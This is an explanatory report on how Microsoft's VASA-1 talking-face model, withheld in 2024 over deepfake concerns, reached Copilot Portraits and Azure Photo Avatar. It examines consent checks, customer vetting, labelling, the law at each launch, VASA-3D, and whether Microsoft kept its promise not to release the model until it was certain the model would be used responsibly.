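Microsoft named VASA-1 in a message on the Copilot server on Discord, a chat service, but not in its launch post, *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*. Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* (2025) quoted the message, in which Microsoft wrote that the experiment "leverages VASA-1" and needs only a single image for each face. Tech Edition considered Microsoft more careful than the makers of Grok, a rival chatbot with a sexualised companion. Neither Tech Edition nor Thurrott mentioned that Microsoft had declined to release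 VASA-1 the year before.

### Photo Avatar on Azure

Azure is Microsoft's cloud-computing business, and its Speech service sells synthetic voices and talking figures to other companies. On 20 November, DONGLI (2025) announced Photo Avatar on behalf of the Speech team in *Advancing Speech Innovation with Azure Speech in Microsoft Foundry*, and named VASA-1 as the model behind it. Customers could use any of 30 standard faces or a custom one made from their own image. The avatars show only the head and can hold a live conversation through an API or appear in finished videos. The airline Gulf Air was already using them to train pilots, cabin crew and engineers.

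DONGLI did not mention consent, approval or the 2024 condition. In the post, DONGLI promoted the ability to create an avatar from a single image, the same feature that had made VASA-1 worrying in 2024. Microsoft's older avatars required a long video shoot.

Photo Avatar was still in preview on 23 February 2026, when *Building Knowledge-Grounded Conversational AI Agents with Azure Speech Photo Avatars* (mhadiputro, 2026) showed developers with an Azure subscription and enough quota how to build a talking assistant with it. The post recommended Photo Avatars for "digital twin" uses, meaning a synthetic double of a particular person. Such a double uses a real person's face, whereas the researchers had presented the technology as one for virtual characters. It isn't impersonation if the person has agreed to it.

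By May 2026, Microsoft was promoting such doubles for business meetings, especially to stand in for busy executives who consent. It did not say which model animates them. The thefts in Hong Kong and Singapore worked because employees believed they were seeing their executives on a video call. If staff get used to meeting authorised doubles, a fake executive on a call may seem less strange to them.

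VASA-1 can animate a face from any recording, including a cloned voice. With the Azure service, customers supply text and Azure generates the voice, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Azure-Speech-Text-to-speech-Avatar*. This difference matters a good deal for fraud, because an impostor can't simply speak into a microphone and have the avatar's face move to match. A customer who wants an avatar to sound like a particular person through Azure has to apply separately for a custom voice, though someone could still replace the soundtrack of a finished video with a clone reading the same words.

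### Whose face a customer can animate

| | Copilot Portraits | Standard Photo Avatar | Custom Photo Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest dated status | Limited experiment, September 2025 | Public preview, February 2026 | Self-serve creation generally available, June 2026 |
| Users | Some adults in three countries | Azure customers | Approved customers, at least until late May 2026 |
| Faces | 40, chosen by Microsoft | 30, chosen by Microsoft | The customer's own image |
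| Consent check | None needed from the user | None needed from the user | Video statement if the face is real |
| AI label | Shown by Microsoft | Left to the customer | Left to the customer |

Only the custom version of Photo Avatar can animate a photograph of someone the customer chooses. Microsoft placed it under Limited Access, a scheme that requires customers to apply and be approved before using certain services. The scheme already covered custom avatars in 2023, before VASA-1 existed, and Microsoft said then that it wanted to counter "the proliferation of harmful deepfakes".

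In documentation from the preview period, Microsoft required a video of the person in the photograph reading a consent statement aloud. Customers could instead submit a picture of an invented person, which required no statement. Microsoft's staff set up each custom photo avatar by hand.

Microsoft described its consent checks in more detail for the older video avatars. According to the July 2025 version of its *How to create a custom text to speech avatar*, staff or software had to confirm that the speaker followed the prescribed script and that their face matched the one in the training footage. The consent statement also had to name the customer's company, which makes it harder for one firm to reuse consent given to another. Microsoft did not say in its photo-avatar instructions whether it compared the face in the consent video with the photograph, although that would be the obvious check.

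The exemption for invented people is the weak point, because image generators make faces that look like photographs. A dishonest customer could upload a stranger's picture and call it synthetic, and an employee would probably recognise a president but not a private citizen. A forged consent video is less of a worry, because anyone who can make a convincing one already has a talking-face generator and little need for Microsoft's.

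Approval was an obstacle in May 2026. In *Custom Avatar*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a customer, Amrutha M (2026), asked why they couldn't create a custom avatar despite having filled in the form. A moderator replied that Microsoft had to review each request, which typically took one or two weeks. On 28 May another moderator added that only "managed" customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team, could have the feature. This rule excludes casual users and most small businesses. It also gives Microsoft a named company to pursue if an avatar is used in a fraud.

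Labelling is looser. DONGLI and mhadiputro mention no watermark or on-screen label for Photo Avatar. In its privacy guidance, Microsoft tells customers that some jurisdictions require them to disclose synthetic video and that they are responsible for complying with the law. Microsoft did the labelling itself for Portraits.

### What changed in June 2026

On 3 June 2026 Microsoft announced that customers could create custom photo avatars themselves in its online portal, in hours rather than weeks. Until then, according to Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026), the only route had been a "white-glove" process that depended on Microsoft's own teams and served a small number of partners.

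Microsoft did not say in the announcement whether customers still needed Limited Access approval, but they probably did. In July 2025, customers were already building their own video avatars in the portal, and Microsoft still required them to apply first, so a self-serve tool can still require approval. Microsoft also kept the review for a closely related service. According to its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice of 6 August, customers who wanted a custom voice for their call centres still needed Limited Access approval and the speaker's explicit consent. But the rule for faces may be different, and Microsoft was advertising the removal of a bottleneck.

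Even if Microsoft still reviews companies before granting access, approving a company once is a weaker control than checking each face it submits. Under the manual process, an employee handled every photograph and could ask questions about a suspicious one. Microsoft now has to rely on automated checks or a review after the fact, and it did not explain in the announcement how the portal distinguishes a photograph of a real person from an invented face.

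### The law at each launch

Several laws that could count as the "proper regulations" in the condition existed already or arrived during the period.

| Rule | Applied from | What it does about a fake talking face |
|---|---|---|
| China's deep-synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Services that edit faces or voices must prompt users to get the person's consent; realistic fakes need labels |
| US Federal Trade Commission impersonation rule | April 2024 | Bans posing as a government body or a business, including their officers |
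| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | May 2025 | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal part | May 2026 | Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | August 2026 | Developers must make synthetic media detectable; users of deepfakes must disclose them |

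The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the main federal deepfake law passed between the refusal and the first product. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, so its criminal part was in force when both Portraits and Photo Avatar launched, and its removal duty began two weeks before self-serve creation. The Act covers only intimate images, so it doesn't apply to a fake finance director asking for a transfer or a fake candidate conceding an election. It also places no duty on a company that builds or rents out a talking-face generator. The harm it addresses is serious, but the VASA-1 team hadn't named it, and a head-only avatar speaking from a script is poorly suited to causing it.

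The EU's rules fit the product much better. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide generators must mark synthetic audio, images and video in a form that software can detect. Businesses that publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for art and satire. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. A custom avatar of a real executive could meet that definition and an invented face might not, but the marking duty covers both.

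Those duties started to apply on 2 August 2026, after all three launches. Portraits also launched in three countries outside the EU. On 19 November 2025, the day before Azure customers got Photo Avatar, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. Microsoft launched its most permissive version of VASA-1 less than two months before the most relevant law took effect. Disclosure rules mainly affect honest companies, because fraudsters have no reason to label their fakes.

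American law on ordinary impersonation still varied by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices and likenesses and can apply to a tool whose main purpose is to copy them without permission. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a similar right nationwide, had not passed Congress when Photo Avatar launched.

If the researchers only wanted users to be subject to rules against deceptive impersonation, they had no legal reason to wait. The trade commission's rule had applied since 1 April 2024, two weeks before they announced VASA-1, and China, where the laboratory is based, had introduced consent and labelling rules for services offered there more than a year earlier. If they wanted rules written for deepfakes that covered fraud and politics as well as intimate images, the United States still had no such national law at the first two launches, and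 the EU's duties took effect after all three. No change in the law between April 2024 and September 2025 explains why Microsoft could offer an animated face in Copilot on the later date but not the earlier one.

### VASA-3D and a narrower refusal

The research team was still withholding its newest work, VASA-3D, when the product teams launched Photo Avatar. VASA-3D turns one photograph into a three-dimensional talking head that viewers can see from different angles. Microsoft Research published the VASA-3D page on 14 November 2025, six days before the Azure announcement.

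To build the head, the researchers use VASA-1 to generate up to ten hours of video of the face, then train a separate model on that video for about 18 hours with four data-centre graphics cards. The trained head runs at 75 frames a second on the same type of desktop card as VASA-1. Fifteen people compared VASA-3D's videos with those of four earlier three-dimensional systems and picked VASA-3D as the most realistic about 94% of the time.

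The preparation time makes VASA-3D less useful for impersonating a new victim than VASA-1, which animates a new photograph immediately. The team still declined to release VASA-3D's full code. In the paper's checklist for the NeurIPS conference, Microsoft Research said this was to prevent misuse "such as deepfake for fraud", a harm it had not named in 2024. There is also a practical reason, since VASA-3D relies on VASA-1 to generate its training videos and turn speech into movement, and a complete release would have included much of VASA-1.

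The researchers offered to share part of the code and the synthetic training videos. The videos could help outside laboratories train forgery detectors. The team reported that its own detectors easily told VASA-3D's videos from real ones and generalised better after training on them, but again published no error rates.

The wording about release also changed. On the VASA-3D page, Microsoft Research wrote that it was not making the models and APIs public "at this time". It did not repeat the requirement of certainty or mention regulations, so the new wording commits the company to almost nothing.

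### Was the condition met?

Two web searches found no statement that Microsoft had met or dropped the condition, though the search was limited and one could exist. Microsoft did not mention the condition in its launch posts for Portraits, Photo Avatar or self-serve creation, where customers would have been most likely to see it. A copy of the *VASA-1* project page from February 2026 still contains the promise, along with the notice that there is "no product or API release plan". Azure customers had by then been able to use the model through an API for three months.

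The best defence of Microsoft is that every product limits impersonation, the misuse the researchers feared when they set the condition. Users of Portraits get faces that belong to nobody they know. Custom avatars require consent from real people, and at least until June 2026 they also required a vetted customer and an approved purpose. Microsoft also began with the most restricted product and widened access over eight months, as a careful company might. It can suspend a customer who breaks its rules. Approving each customer gives a company far better grounds for confidence than posting a download link would.

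This defence conflicts with the wording of the condition, which also covered products and APIs. Photo Avatar is both. Microsoft had therefore promised to hold back even a supervised service of this kind until it was certain, and supervision alone doesn't exempt Photo Avatar from that promise.

The access controls were not new either, as Microsoft was already vetting customers for custom avatars in 2023. If vetting was enough to make the company certain in November 2025, the researchers could have cited the same scheme in April 2024. Something else must have changed, perhaps the results of internal testing, the quality of rival generators or the commercial appeal of chatbots with faces. Microsoft's launch posts include no figures on rejected applications or misuse that would help outsiders choose between these explanations.

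It's also possible that nobody at Microsoft formally decided that the condition had been met. The promise came from the research team, and the product divisions may never have felt bound by it. That would explain why the page stayed the same while Azure sold the model. It would also mean that readers in 2024 mistook a statement by nine researchers for a company commitment.

The evidence supports the defence more on safety than on accountability. The controls probably prevented most of the impersonation that an open demo would have allowed, at least while staff handled each custom face. But Microsoft never showed that it was certain the technology would be used responsibly, and it released a product and an API without publicly explaining what had become of its promise.
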